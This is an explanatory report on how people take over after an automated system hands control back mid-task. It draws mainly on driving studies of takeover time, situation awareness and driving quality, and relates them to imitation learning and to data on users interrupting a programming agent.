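# Human takeover after an automated system defers mid-task: its cost, its reliability and the worth of the resulting label

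## What it means for a person to take over mid-task

Some automated systems work on a task until they reach something they cannot handle, or until their calculations yield no clear next step, and then stop and leave the rest to a person. The decision to stop is a deferral, and the person's resumption of control is a takeover. Researchers have studied takeovers most closely in cars, where the person may have only seconds to respond. Takeovers also occur with software that writes and machines that learn by copying people.

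For example, Mercedes-Benz says its Drive Pilot system controls a car's speed, distance and lane position in heavy traffic on suitable stretches of German motorway, at up to 60 km/h. Autonomous Vehicle International lists heavy rain, heavy fog, temporary roadworks and emergency vehicles that need to pass among the conditions the system cannot handle. When the sensors detect one of these, the car issues a takeover request, a signal that the driver should take the wheel. The driver has ten seconds to respond, according to Good Morning America. If the driver does nothing, the car brakes to a standstill in its lane, turns on the hazard lights and unlocks the doors for rescuers. Engineers use the term "time budget" for the time between the request and the moment when the system can no longer cope.

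The prefix is everything the system has written or done by the time a person takes over. Suppose a sales representative has a program that drafts her replies to clients, and a client has complained that an order came three weeks late. The program writes a greeting, two sentences of apology and the words "To make up for the delay, we would like to offer you", then stops and prompts her to continue. That text is the prefix, and she has to finish the letter from there. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) also uses a sales representative who emails clients, as an example of work that a learning machine cannot practise by starting over.

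### The stages of a takeover

A takeover consists of several overlapping events. In *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, a 2021 review of 71 driving studies, Cao, Zhou and colleagues divide a takeover into orientation, initiation and execution of the action.

Orientation begins with the request, which may be a tone, a light or a vibration. The driver has to notice it, stop any other activity, such as playing a game on a phone, and look back at the road. Next the driver scans the surroundings, works out what is happening and decides how to respond, while returning hands and feet to the controls. Initiation ends with the first deliberate movement of the wheel or pedal. The driver must then complete the manoeuvre and settle into steady control. Researchers seldom time this last part, and only three of the 71 studies measured the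 time to the end of a lane change.

Having their hands on the wheel is poor evidence that drivers understand the situation. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, reports that the time drivers need to get physically ready changes little between scenarios, perhaps because the movement is close to a reflex. The review therefore measures takeover time up to the driver's first conscious input.

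These stages come from driving, but they apply fairly well by analogy to the letter. The representative notices the prompt, leaves her other mail, reads the complaint and the draft, works out which concessions are already in the draft, decides what to offer, and types. She may need another sentence to find the tone. Two differences matter. She can take her time, which the driver can't do, and much of what she needs to know is in the prefix itself, while much of what the driver needs to know is outside the car.

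### Situation awareness and the loop

The understanding that a driver has to rebuild is called situation awareness. The engineer Mica Endsley's standard definition has three levels: perceiving what is around, comprehending what it means, and projecting what it will do next. Tan and Zhang, in *The Relationship Between Takeover Request Lead Time and Drivers’ Situation Awareness*, turned these levels into questions. In their 2021 online experiment, 31 licensed drivers played a game on their phones while a video showed an automated car nearing a motorway exit. When asked to take over, they pressed the space bar once they felt ready, and the video froze. The experimenters then asked whether the car ahead had its turn signal on (perception), what that car intended to do (comprehension), and what the participant now needed to do about it (projection).

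A person can pass one level and fail another. When the request came 60 seconds before the exit, participants noticed the turn signal more often than they worked out what it implied. They answered 80 per cent of the perception questions and 56 per cent of the comprehension questions correctly.

People who lose this awareness while a machine does the work are said to be "out of the loop". The phrase appears in a 1972 patent for automated aircraft control, and the loop is probably the engineer's control loop, in which a controller senses a change, responds and senses the result. Later authors used the phrase so loosely that a working group from Europe, North America and Japan set out to define it. The group's paper, *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018), describes a driver who controls the car and monitors the situation as in the loop, one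 who only monitors as on the loop, and one who does not monitor as out of the loop, even with both hands on the wheel. The group treats these as regions on a continuum, since a driver may, for instance, stay partly involved by feeling the automation's steering through the wheel.

Which of these conditions a car's design permits depends on its level of automation, on the scale published by SAE International (2022), an engineering association. At Level 2 the car steers, accelerates and brakes, and the driver must supervise it constantly and step in whenever safety requires. At Level 3 the car drives itself under limited conditions, and the driver must drive when the system requests it. A Level 2 driver is thus supposed to stay on the loop, while a Level 3 driver may leave it. (These levels have nothing to do with Endsley's.)

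Mercedes-Benz has since dropped Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system. According to 快科技's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), the S-Class launched in January 2026 no longer offers it because customers seldom used it, and the company plans to go from advanced Level 2 systems straight to Level 4, where no one has to take over. BMW has also left its Level 3 system out of the revised 7 Series, citing weak demand, as Padeanu reported in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026). China is preparing for more Level 3 cars. A mandatory standard that takes effect in July 2027 will require every Level 3 system to monitor whether the driver is able to take over, according to 蔺's *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测* (2026).

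### Requested takeovers and interventions

Drivers still have to take over after a return to Level 2, but they can't count on a request to do so, as they can at Level 3. They often have to notice the problem unaided and act on it. A takeover that a person starts without being asked is an intervention. Because no signal triggers its first stage, an intervention depends on the person already being on the loop.

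Even a Level 3 driver may need to intervene if the car fails without issuing a request. TU Dresden (2022) studied that case with the testing company DEKRA and found that people were only partly able to take the wheel quickly and safely after a technical malfunction.

Both kinds of stop also occur in office work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares 500,000 completed turns of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, with 500,000 occasions on which users interrupted it. An AI model sorted the reasons, so the percentages are approximate. The agent stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35 per cent). Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent). Another 17 per cent of interruptions occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Many of these stops are not full takeovers,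 since the user answers and the agent carries on. The closest to a takeover are the interruptions in which users had received enough help to proceed alone (7 per cent) or wanted to take the next step themselves (7 per cent).

Newer users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20 per cent of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in over 40 per cent. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step to watching for when they were needed, which would put them "on the loop" in Merat and colleagues' sense.

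The two kinds of takeover yield different training data. Those the machine requests cluster where its calculations are indecisive, and those a person initiates cluster where the person saw something to object to. When a person doesn't intervene, the reason is also ambiguous, because they may have approved of what the machine did or may have been looking elsewhere.

### Learning by imitation, with queries

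Imitation learning trains a system (the imitator) to act as a particular person (the demonstrator) would. Each choice the demonstrator makes serves as a label, the correct answer for the situation in which she made it. In the simplest arrangement, she does the whole job many times, the imitator learns from the recordings, and then it works alone.

This arrangement is weak because the imitator's actions change what comes next. If it writes one uncharacteristic sentence early in a letter, it has to continue a letter that the demonstrator never wrote, and the recordings contain little that shows how. Earlier theory avoided this problem by assuming that the environment restarts, so that a driving system gets a new car after every crash. Cohen and colleagues drop that assumption, because a relationship with a client cannot be restarted, and let the imitator keep learning while it works.

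Their imitator keeps a large stock of candidate models of the demonstrator and gives most weight to those that best predicted her past choices. At every step it takes the few models with the most weight and assigns each possible action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose it is using two models, and the text so far is "we would like to offer you". One model gives "a discount" a probability of 0.7, "a refund" 0.2 and "a free upgrade" 0.1. The other swaps the first two figures. The lowest values are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to 0.5. So half the time the imitator writes one of the three phrases itself, and the other half it makes a query, which means it lets the demonstrator choose. If the models agree, the lowest values add up to 1 and no query occurs.

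The imitator queries the demonstrator when its models disagree about how she behaves, not merely because her behavior varies. If both models predict that she offers discounts and refunds equally often, the imitator picks one at random, as she might.

Because the imitator repeats this calculation at each step, the queries fall wherever the models disagree, which is rarely at the beginning. If each word of a 300-word letter independently has a 1 per cent chance of triggering a query, the chance of at least one query is about 95 per cent, and the chance that any given query falls on the first word is one in 300. Real queries will be less evenly spread, and they become rarer as the imitator learns. In a toy simulation of a travel agent's assistant, Cohen and colleagues counted an average of about 487 queries over 32,768 steps. They use the term "query record" for a log of whether the demonstrator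 or the imitator chose each past action. For a letter, the record would typically contain long runs of the imitator's words with a few of the demonstrator's in between.

### Speed, quality and what the action reveals

Researchers can ask how long a person takes to resume control, how well she then performs, and whether her action shows what she would have done unaided. Driving research has concentrated on the first two questions. Cao and colleagues treat time and quality separately and included only studies that measured both, excluding 21 papers that lacked an objective measure of quality and seven that lacked a measure of time. The distinction matters because a driver given little time can take over quickly but badly, overreacting at the wheel. Liang and colleagues cite average takeover times from under one second to almost twenty seconds, but these figures don't measure whether the car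 stayed in its lane.

For road safety, it hardly matters what the driver would have done unaided, as long as she gets past the roadworks without harm. It matters a great deal for an imitator, which is meant to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour. This section compares two sets of probabilities for the demonstrator's next action. The uninterrupted policy applies when she has done the whole task so far, and the takeover policy applies when a machine has done part of it.

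In the earlier example, the letter broke off at "we would like to offer you". Suppose the representative who takes over never offers compensation for late deliveries when she writes the whole letter herself. She would have written two lines with an explanation and a date for the next shipment. Instead, she reads the draft and within a few seconds types "10 per cent off your next order", because the draft already contained a promise and deleting it would have taken longer than keeping it. The sentence is clear, the offer is within her authority and the client is satisfied. The query record will correctly show that she chose those words, but an imitator that treats them as a sample of how she answers complaints will learn to give discounts.

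## Measuring how long a takeover takes

Takeover time depends on when researchers start the clock, which event stops it and which statistic they report. Suppose an automated car is approaching a broken-down lorry in its lane. Three seconds after the lorry comes into view, the car sounds a tone. Counting from the tone, the driver looks at the road at 0.8 seconds, touches the wheel at 1.6 seconds and has turned it by two degrees at 2.4 seconds. The automation switches off at 2.5 seconds. A researcher could record this takeover as anything from 0.8 seconds, measured from the tone to the driver's look at the road, to 5.5 seconds, measured from the lorry coming into view to the automation switching off.

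### When the clock starts

Most researchers measure takeover time from the takeover request. *Road vehicles — Human performance and state in the context of automated driving* (2020), technical report 21959 from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), does the same. Liang and colleagues summarise its definition as the time from the start of the request to the start of manual driving. The report is informational, so researchers don't have to follow it.

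A takeover request can have more than one starting point. If a light comes on half a second before a tone, timing from the light makes the takeover half a second longer than timing from the tone. *Am I Driving or Are You or Are We Both?*, a 2017 conference paper by Wintersberger, Green and Riener, raises this problem but doesn't resolve it.

If a tyre goes flat or the steering breaks and the car makes no request, ISO allows timing to start at the first sign of failure that the driver could perceive. Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021), in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*, a review of 36 simulator studies, count from when the danger becomes visible. If the car in the example had stayed silent and the driver had done the same things at the same times, this rule would give 5.4 seconds instead of 2.4.

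If a driver can see an obstacle, such as a lorry, and also hears a tone requesting a takeover, it is impossible to tell which one the driver responded to. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) excluded 16 records from its meta-analysis for this reason. In one of those experiments, the obstacle was visible three seconds before the request, so drivers could take over before hearing it.

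The problem is worse on real roads, where drivers using Level 2 assistance often intervene unprompted. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) therefore times each driver's first action relative to when the assistance switched off. This gives the order of events but not a takeover time.

### Which event stops the clock

Liang and colleagues point out that researchers interpret "the start of manual driving" in two ways. Some take it to mean physical readiness, which a driver shows by putting hands on the wheel or pressing a button. Others take it to mean the first conscious input to steering or speed. The driver of the example car takes 1.6 seconds by the first definition and 2.4 by the second. The British standards body's vocabulary of automated driving (BSI, 2023) ends the measured time at a "significant intentional intervention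 by the human driver", which can include pressing a switch that turns the automation off.

Researchers commonly count a driver's input as "significant", and stop the clock, when the steering wheel has turned by more than two degrees or the brake pedal has moved by more than 10 per cent of its range. Wintersberger and colleagues suggest 5 per cent for the pedals, so pressing the brake to 7 per cent would stop the clock only under their threshold. A few laboratories use the acceleration of the steering wheel instead of its angle.

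When the automation switches off depends partly on the car. According to ISO, a Level 2 system may switch off as soon as it issues the request, while a more highly automated one may keep driving until the driver intervenes, and even then wait until manual driving is safe. In the public-road experiment in *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* (Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten, 2024), participants had to hold down two buttons for 0.6 seconds to regain control. Every time measured to switch-off includes that delay, however alert the driver was.

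In ordinary Level 2 driving, the driver's first action and the switch-off of the assistance usually happen almost together. Wang and Zhou found that drivers began braking or steering before the switch-off in 65.6 per cent of the takeovers that involved either action, but the median lead was only 0.08 seconds. The danger continues after both events. In takeovers with braking, the average time to collision with the car ahead kept falling until about 1.2 seconds after switch-off.

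Researchers also use the same words for different intervals. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, a 2025 study with real cars, uses "takeover reaction time" for the interval from the request to the driver's first control, and "takeover time" for the interval between the driver's takeover and the collision. Anyone who copies a figure from one paper into another design has to check when the measured interval starts and ends.

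### What 129 studies found

The meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues covers 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The averages range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The tasks at the two ends of this range had little in common. Near the fast end, participants took an average of 0.87 seconds to brake when they saw a conspicuous red stop sign, while participants at the slow end had a 60-second countdown.

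Zhang and colleagues analysed these figures in three ways. The within-study analysis takes two conditions from the same experiment, such as driving with and without a phone in the hand, and averages the difference in seconds across all experiments that made the comparison. Because the experimenters held other conditions constant, the difference can be attributed to the phone. The between-study analysis correlates average takeover times with 18 features of the experiments, including the participants' mean age and the time budget. It uses much more data, but experiments that differ in one feature tend to differ in others too. The third, a mixed-effects model, predicts the logarithm of the average takeover time from several features at once and gives each study its own baseline.

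The table compares the within-study differences with those from the model. The model's figures are changes from the 2.15 seconds it predicts for a typical experiment. In that experiment, the car is at Level 3 or above, the situation is urgent, the takeover request includes sound, the driver is doing a visual task that leaves the hands free, and there is no other traffic to consider.

| Change in conditions | Difference within studies | Difference in the model |
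|---|---|---|
| Longer time budget (in the model, low instead of high urgency) | +1.35 s | +1.28 s |
| Device held in the hand | +1.33 s | +0.56 s |
| Visual task with hands free, instead of none | +0.29 s | +0.20 s |
| Other traffic, instead of none | +0.49 s | +0.43 s |
| Sound, instead of a visual request only (in the model, instead of no sound) | −1.41 s | −0.51 s |
| Second takeover, instead of first | −1.00 s | not included |

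Drivers take longer to take over when they have more time. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a distinction, drawn from earlier work on braking, between the ability to respond quickly and the motivation to do so. A driver with 20 seconds may check the mirrors and shift in the seat before touching the wheel, so if she takes five seconds, she may not have needed all five. By analogy, if the sales representative in the earlier example pauses for a long time before typing, the pause is poor evidence of how fast she could have taken over.

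Handheld devices seem to delay takeover largely for physical reasons. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that moving the arms from the other task to the controls took longer than perceiving and processing the alert. Purely auditory or mental tasks had no significant association with takeover time, which is a little surprising, since they also draw attention away from the road.

In the meta-analysis, drivers were about one second faster at their second takeover than at their first, which is a large effect. Only the within-study analysis makes this comparison. The other two methods do not include practice as a feature, although the abstract attributes the finding to all three. Since 92 of the 129 studies put the same participants through more than one condition, many published averages probably mix first attempts with practised ones.

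Drivers took over 1.41 seconds faster with either vibration or sound than with a purely visual request, but each comparison rests on five or fewer studies. Alerts that also indicated the hazard's location made almost no difference to speed, though they may help drivers choose the right manoeuvre, which takeover time doesn't measure.

Age had no consistent effect on takeover time. Six experiments that compared younger and older groups, one with mean ages of 20 and 70, found no clear difference. Across studies, groups with a higher mean age were somewhat slower (a correlation of 0.22), but older people also tended to take part in different kinds of experiment, in more realistic simulators. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers, whose simple reactions are slower, may compensate by taking over promptly even when they have time to spare. They also repeat other researchers' advice that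 future studies should include drivers over 80.

### A later review that partly disagrees

Sekadakis and Yannis, of the National Technical University of Athens, reviewed 51 studies in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time* (2025). They too found that takeover times were longer with longer time budgets, by 1.8 per cent for each extra second, and shorter when the car issued a request. Contrary to the earlier findings, takeover times were 10.8 per cent shorter for each step up from free-flowing traffic and 36.7 per cent longer when requests were urgent.

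The results may conflict partly because the two teams measured different things. Zhang and colleagues recorded whether the driver had to take any other road user into account, while Sekadakis and Yannis graded the volume of traffic. A driver who must find a gap before changing lanes needs time to look, but a driver surrounded by cars may already have been watching the road, which is the explanation Sekadakis and Yannis favour for their own result. Zhang and colleagues also defined urgency mainly by the time available. Sekadakis and Yannis estimated the effect of the time budget separately, so their figure for urgency probably reflects something else about the request or the scenario.

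Comparing results across studies is a more serious problem, because it can reverse the direction of an effect. In the data of Zhang and colleagues, a request shortened takeover time by 0.58 seconds within experiments. Across experiments, however, takeover time averaged 2.75 seconds in conditions with a request and 2.40 seconds in those without one. This is probably because experiments with requests mostly simulated cars at Level 3 or above, whose drivers had more time and more distractions.

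Sekadakis and Yannis used a regression across studies, which can be distorted in the same way. Their estimate that requests cut takeover time by 64.7 per cent also looks too high compared with the within-study difference of 0.58 seconds, or about a fifth of the average takeover time. The within-study results therefore deserve more weight on urgency. The case for favouring them on traffic is weaker, because the within-study figure comes from at most five experiments.

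### Why the mean is the wrong figure for design

A designer needs to know how long slow drivers take, which an average doesn't show. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton reviewed 25 earlier studies, whose average takeover times had a mean of 2.96 seconds. They then tested 26 drivers in a simulator, with requests that were not urgent, and recorded times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. Wang and Zhou note that the distribution had a heavy tail of slow responses, and Eriksson and Stanton urged researchers to report whole distributions. Some of the slow drivers could have gone faster, since nothing hurried them, but many drivers would not have been ready if the system had allowed only three seconds.

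Published mean takeover times can also be too low. In an experiment with an obstacle ahead, no recorded takeover time can be longer than the time to the collision. Zhang and colleagues add that participants who never react are left out of the average, though designers should worry about them most.

Takeover times usually vary more when their mean is higher. Across 397 experimental conditions, the correlation between the mean and the standard deviation was 0.82. If a design change raises the mean from two seconds to four, the slowest drivers will probably take over more than two seconds later than before.

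Takeover times are lopsided, because a driver can be very late but cannot respond before the request. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, has this shape. For example, suppose the mean is 3 seconds and the standard deviation is 1.5 seconds. The variance of the logarithm is then ln(1 + (1.5/3)²) = 0.223, so its standard deviation is 0.472. Its mean is ln 3 − 0.223/2 = 0.987. Each percentile is exp(0.987 + 0.472*z*), where *z* is the corresponding point on the standard bell curve, such as 1.645 for the 95th percentile. The last column shows the percentiles for an ordinary bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation.

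| Drivers who have taken over | *z* | Lognormal | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 0 | 2.7 s | 3.0 s |
| 95 per cent | 1.645 | 5.8 s | 5.5 s |
| 99 per cent | 2.326 | 8.1 s | 6.5 s |
| 99.9 per cent | 3.090 | 11.6 s | 7.6 s |

If the car allowed only the mean of 3 seconds, about 41 per cent of these drivers would be too late. Twice the mean would still be too short for about 4 per cent. (How much more time a system should add for the manoeuvre itself is a separate matter.)

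The two curves almost agree at the 95th percentile but are four seconds apart at the 99.9th. Ordinary experiments can't show which is right that far into the tail. Many of the studies in the meta-analysis had about 20 participants, and with one takeover each, about one such study in five would include a driver beyond the 99th percentile.

The example is realistic near the middle of the distribution. Zhang and colleagues calculated from fourteen studies reporting both a mean and a median that the mean is typically 1.123 times the median, and in the example the ratio is 1.118. The far tail is an assumption. Zhang and colleagues found that a lognormal curve fitted their data better than a bell curve, but those data were group averages, not individual drivers' times. The takeover time of a driver who has fallen asleep may not fit the curve at all. Zhang and colleagues warn that accidents may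 come from such extreme cases, and that their analysis can't show which time budget is safe.

### What simulators leave out

Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. In a simulator, participants expect to have to take over. Martens and Zhang (2020) remark in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that participants in the meta-analysis's studies know they are in an experiment, and almost all the experiments that Soares and colleagues reviewed began with a practice drive. Expecting a request and having practised are both advantages that a car owner who has had no request for a month lacks. In the meta-analysis, drivers who could anticipate the request were 0.54 seconds faster, and those who had already taken over once were a full second faster.

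The automated stretches are often short as well. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), a simulator study, the request came at a random moment between 30 and 60 seconds after the automation took control. Participants could not predict the exact second, but so short a wait is very different from an hour of uneventful motorway driving. *Automation Aftereffects*, by Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, reports that longer automation seems to make people drive worse afterwards in simulators. Zhang and colleagues could not estimate how the duration of automated driving affects takeover time because too many papers did not report it.

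Both of these objections imply that simulator times are too short. But a simulated crash hurts nobody, so participants may feel less need to hurry, which would make the times too long. The size of the combined error is unknown. Zhang and colleagues found that the simulator's realism had no significant effect, but they grouped real cars with moving simulators, so their result can't show how far simulator times differ from real ones. They suggest that simulators may correctly show which conditions slow drivers down, even where the number of seconds is wrong.

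Evidence from the road is still limited. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers and calculate an average time of 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure from the meta-analysis. The drivers were probably mostly test drivers, whose job was to watch for trouble, so this doesn't show that ordinary drivers are faster on the road.

Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten tested 30 Volvo employees in real traffic around Gothenburg. A second driver in the back seat used hidden controls to simulate the automation. The participants had practised the takeover beforehand and received four requests in about an hour, each after four to six minutes of automated driving. Both objections to simulators therefore apply to this study too, though the one about the length of the drive applies less strongly. The participants had six seconds to take control, but their attention to the road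 didn't return to its usual level until about 15 seconds after the request.

Wang and Zhou's recordings come much closer to everyday use. They contain 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers, and no experimenter staged the hazards. Many of the recordings came from volunteers who use openpilot, driver-assistance software that owners add to their cars, and who may be more interested in automation than most people. More importantly, the drivers were supposed to be supervising a Level 2 system throughout, so the recordings can't show how long someone takes to respond to a request after watching a film for half an hour.

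Measuring that would require logs from privately owned Level 3 cars that record the time of every takeover request, how long the car had been driving itself beforehand, and which drivers never responded. Now that Mercedes-Benz and BMW have dropped their Level 3 systems, the next large set of such logs may have to come from China.

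## Checking whether the driver understands the situation and drives well

A short takeover time shows that a driver acted quickly, but she may have acted without knowing what was in the next lane. Researchers therefore also measure what drivers have noticed and how well they drive. Drivers often regain control of the car several seconds before they understand the traffic around it.

### Control returns before understanding

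In August 2015, researchers from the German insurers and the Technical University of Braunschweig tested 60 people aged 20 to 76 in a motorway simulator. *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, by Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, describes four groups: one drove manually, one supervised the automation, one read newspaper articles on a tablet and one played Tetris on a tablet. Each drive lasted about five minutes. After the takeover request, the car kept driving safely until the driver took over, but it stopped if the driver had not done so within ten seconds.

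In the Tetris group, 90 per cent of drivers had looked at the road after 3 to 4 seconds, had their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals after 6 to 7, and had switched off the automation after 7 to 8. But it took 12 to 15 seconds before 90 per cent had glanced at a mirror and the speedometer. Some were therefore driving at motorway speed without having checked what was behind them or how fast they were going.

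Automation accounts for only part of this delay. The manual drivers were warned at the same moments and also needed time to check the mirror and the speedometer. The distracted drivers checked them up to five seconds later than the manual drivers, so most of the 12 to 15 seconds is time that people took even without automation. Supervising drivers were quicker than distracted ones, and about 90 per cent of them had their hands on the wheel within 2.5 seconds, but they still reacted later than manual drivers.

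The late checks did not lead to obviously worse driving. Drivers who had used the automation braked for critical events as promptly as manual drivers, kept as much distance from the car ahead, and had about as many collisions and critical situations. The most distracted drivers drove somewhat more slowly after taking over, which Kuehn and colleagues interpret as caution. But with 60 people in four groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in collisions. The recommended takeover period of more than eight seconds covers only switching off the automation, not checking the mirror.

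Eye-tracking doesn't interrupt the driver, but it records where her eyes pointed, not what she learned. She may glance at the mirror and miss the motorcycle in it, or notice a lorry in the corner of her eye without looking straight at it.

### Rebuilding the scene from memory

Another method is to stop the simulation and ask the driver what was happening, as Tan and Zhang did in their motorway-exit experiment. Lu (2020), in *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving*, used a version without verbal questions. Thirty-four people aged 20 to 31 watched clips lasting 1 to 20 seconds, filmed from the driver's seat of a simulated car on a three-lane motorway with four or six other cars around it. After each clip, they placed the other cars on a plan of the road and marked whether each was slower than, faster than or as fast as their own.

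Participants more often placed the right number of cars in roughly the right positions after longer clips, but the improvement levelled off at 7 to 12 seconds. Their judgements of relative speed were still improving between 12 and 20 seconds. A driver who knows there is a car behind her in the left lane, but not how fast it is approaching, can't yet tell whether it is safe to pull out. Participants also glanced at the mirrors less often as a clip went on, which suggests they first worked out where the cars were and then watched individual cars.

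These times are probably close to a best case. The participants were young, had no phone to put down and did not have to steer. They also knew a memory test was coming, and Lu excluded two of them for using their hands and fingers as a memory aid.

In a second experiment, 32 people watched similar clips, some of which showed the car ahead slowing to a standstill. They had to choose between braking, swerving left, swerving right and leaving the automation in control. After watching a hazardous scene for nine seconds, they chose correctly only 75 per cent of the time. The hazard impaired their memory of the other cars only in the one-second clips, where it kept them from checking the rear-view mirror.

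Tan and Zhang found that awareness levelled off later, at 16 to 30 seconds. Their participants first had to leave a game on their phones, and they had to keep track of the exit, the speed limit and their own turn signal as well as two other cars. On average they answered 64 per cent of the questions correctly when the request came 6 seconds before the exit, 84 per cent at 16 seconds and 67 per cent at 60 seconds. A plausible explanation for the fall at 60 seconds is that people chose when to take over, and those who did so long before the exit had seen less of what the other cars were going to do. After adjusting for this, Tan and Zhang found no significant increase beyond 16 seconds and no significant difference between 16 and 60 seconds.

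The scores for the shortest warnings are probably too high. Tan and Zhang left out 35 trials in which participants missed the exit, since awareness no longer mattered by then, but those participants had probably understood the situation least. With eight seconds' warning, only 20 of the 30 participants remained in the analysis, though some trials were lost for technical reasons.

Critics of frozen-scene questions say the questions capture only snapshots and rely heavily on memory. A wrong answer may mean that the driver never saw a car or that she forgot it while answering the previous question. People who expect questions may also look for the answers instead of for danger. In the method's defence, Lu cites several studies in which people with higher scores also performed the task better.

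### Spotting danger before it develops

A 2018 Dutch simulator study tested whether drivers noticed latent hazards. A latent hazard is a situation where the signs of danger are visible but nothing has happened yet, such as a parked van that could hide a pedestrian. Fifty people played a game on a tablet during an automated drive of about 45 minutes. The car approached eight latent hazards and asked the driver to take over each time, with either four or six seconds' notice.

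Among 43 participants, drivers with four seconds' notice looked at 29 per cent of the hazards on average, and those with six seconds looked at 47 per cent. Both groups used automation, so the study doesn't show how many hazards a driver without it would have spotted. Lu cites a 2016 simulator study by Samuel and colleagues that did compare automated with manual driving, using warnings of 4, 6, 8 and 12 seconds. Drivers needed at least eight seconds to detect a latent pedestrian hazard as accurately as when they had been driving all along.

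Hazard detection is closer to what matters for safety than a count of remembered cars. But none of the eight Dutch hazards turned into an emergency, so the study can't show what the drivers would have done in one. A driver who looked at the van without thinking of a pedestrian passed the test, while one who slowed down out of general caution without looking at it failed.

Anyone who trains a system on what drivers do after a takeover should account for these delays. For the first ten seconds or so, the recorded steering and braking may come from a person who hasn't yet seen what she would have seen had she been driving throughout. The same may be true of the sales representative if she starts typing before rereading the complaint, though this is only an analogy.

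### What counts as driving well

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure takeover quality. Cao and colleagues reviewed 71 studies, and the table lists some common measures with the number of those studies that used each.

| Measure | What it records | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in lane position | How much the car wanders within its lane | 19 |
| Minimum time to collision | How close in time the car came to hitting something | 17 |
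| Variation in steering angle | How much the driver moves the wheel | 11 |
| Average speed | Whether the driver slows down after taking over | 11 |
| Steering reversals | How often the driver turns one way and then back | 8 |
| Maximum acceleration or braking | How abruptly the car changes speed | 7 |
| Collisions | How many crashes occurred | 7 |

Several of these measures are ambiguous. Hard braking is a fault if the driver had plenty of time and the right response if she didn't. A low speed may reflect caution, but Kuehn and colleagues counted slowing almost to a stop as a critical event. Crashes are unambiguous but rare, which may be why few of the studies rely on them.

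Time to collision is the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is approaching it, assuming neither changes speed. Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h and requests a takeover seven seconds before it would hit a stationary lorry. One driver swerves into the next lane at once and leaves her own lane with five seconds to spare. Another checks the mirror, waits for a gap and leaves with three seconds to spare. A study that measured only takeover time and time to collision with the lorry would rate the first driver's takeover as safer, even if a car 20 metres behind her in the next lane was travelling at 130 km/h and would hit her in 2.4 seconds unless it braked.

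Time pressure makes such mistakes more likely. Lu cites a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues in which drivers braked and steered more abruptly when they had five seconds before a collision than when they had seven. McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Computational Simulations of Behavior During Automated Driving Takeovers*, reviewed 83 articles on takeovers and also found that less time led to more crashes, smaller safety margins and less steady steering.

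A 2015 experiment at Stanford University tested how little time drivers need to take over. The 27 participants had nothing else to do while the car drove itself, and most of them watched the road. As the car approached a curve at 45 miles per hour, with roadworks blocking one lane, a voice announced "Emergency, automation off" 2, 5 or 8 seconds before the roadworks. The car gave up control at once, unlike the car in the insurers' study.

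With two seconds to take over, three of the nine drivers failed to stay in the open lane. One left the road, one drove into oncoming traffic and one hit an excavator. With five or eight seconds, everyone got through. Increasing the time from five to eight seconds made no significant difference to steering or lane position, but average comfort rose from 5.2 to 8.7 on a ten-point scale. Some drivers in the eight-second group were confused because they couldn't yet see why the car had handed over control.

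*Tunneled In* (2017) repeated the three warning times with 30 people who were playing a game on a tablet. Few drivers negotiated the hazard safely with two seconds of warning, and the majority did so with five or eight. This wording is too loose to tell whether the game made a difference. The abstract of the 2015 experiment describes its results in nearly the same words, but it uses "few" for six out of nine drivers and "the majority" for all of them.

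The 2015 result also comes from a fairly simple task. Rows of traffic cones marked the path, so a driver could follow it without knowing what was behind her. Five seconds may be enough for that but too short for a lane change in traffic, which requires judging speed, something Lu's participants were still getting better at after 12 seconds.

### Whether awareness predicts good driving

*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) tested whether drivers who understand the situation also drive better. If they always did, measuring either awareness or driving quality would be enough. In a simulator, 57 drivers each took over nine times, with varying traffic and memory tasks of varying difficulty. They always had seven seconds to avoid a collision ahead. The analysis covers 466 takeovers.

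The researchers measured awareness by tracking drivers' eye movements and asking them questions, such as how alert they had been before the request. They also estimated spare capacity, a driver's ability to handle the task minus the task's demands. A machine-learning model then predicted each outcome from characteristics such as age, experience and trust in automation. The table shows how much the typical prediction error changed when the researchers added awareness or spare capacity to the model. Changes in parentheses are not statistically significant.

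| Outcome | With awareness | With spare capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Time to press the takeover button | −9.2% | (−2.8%) |
| Time to look back at the road | −9.7% | (−1.2%) |
| Takeover time | −5.6% | −11.8% |
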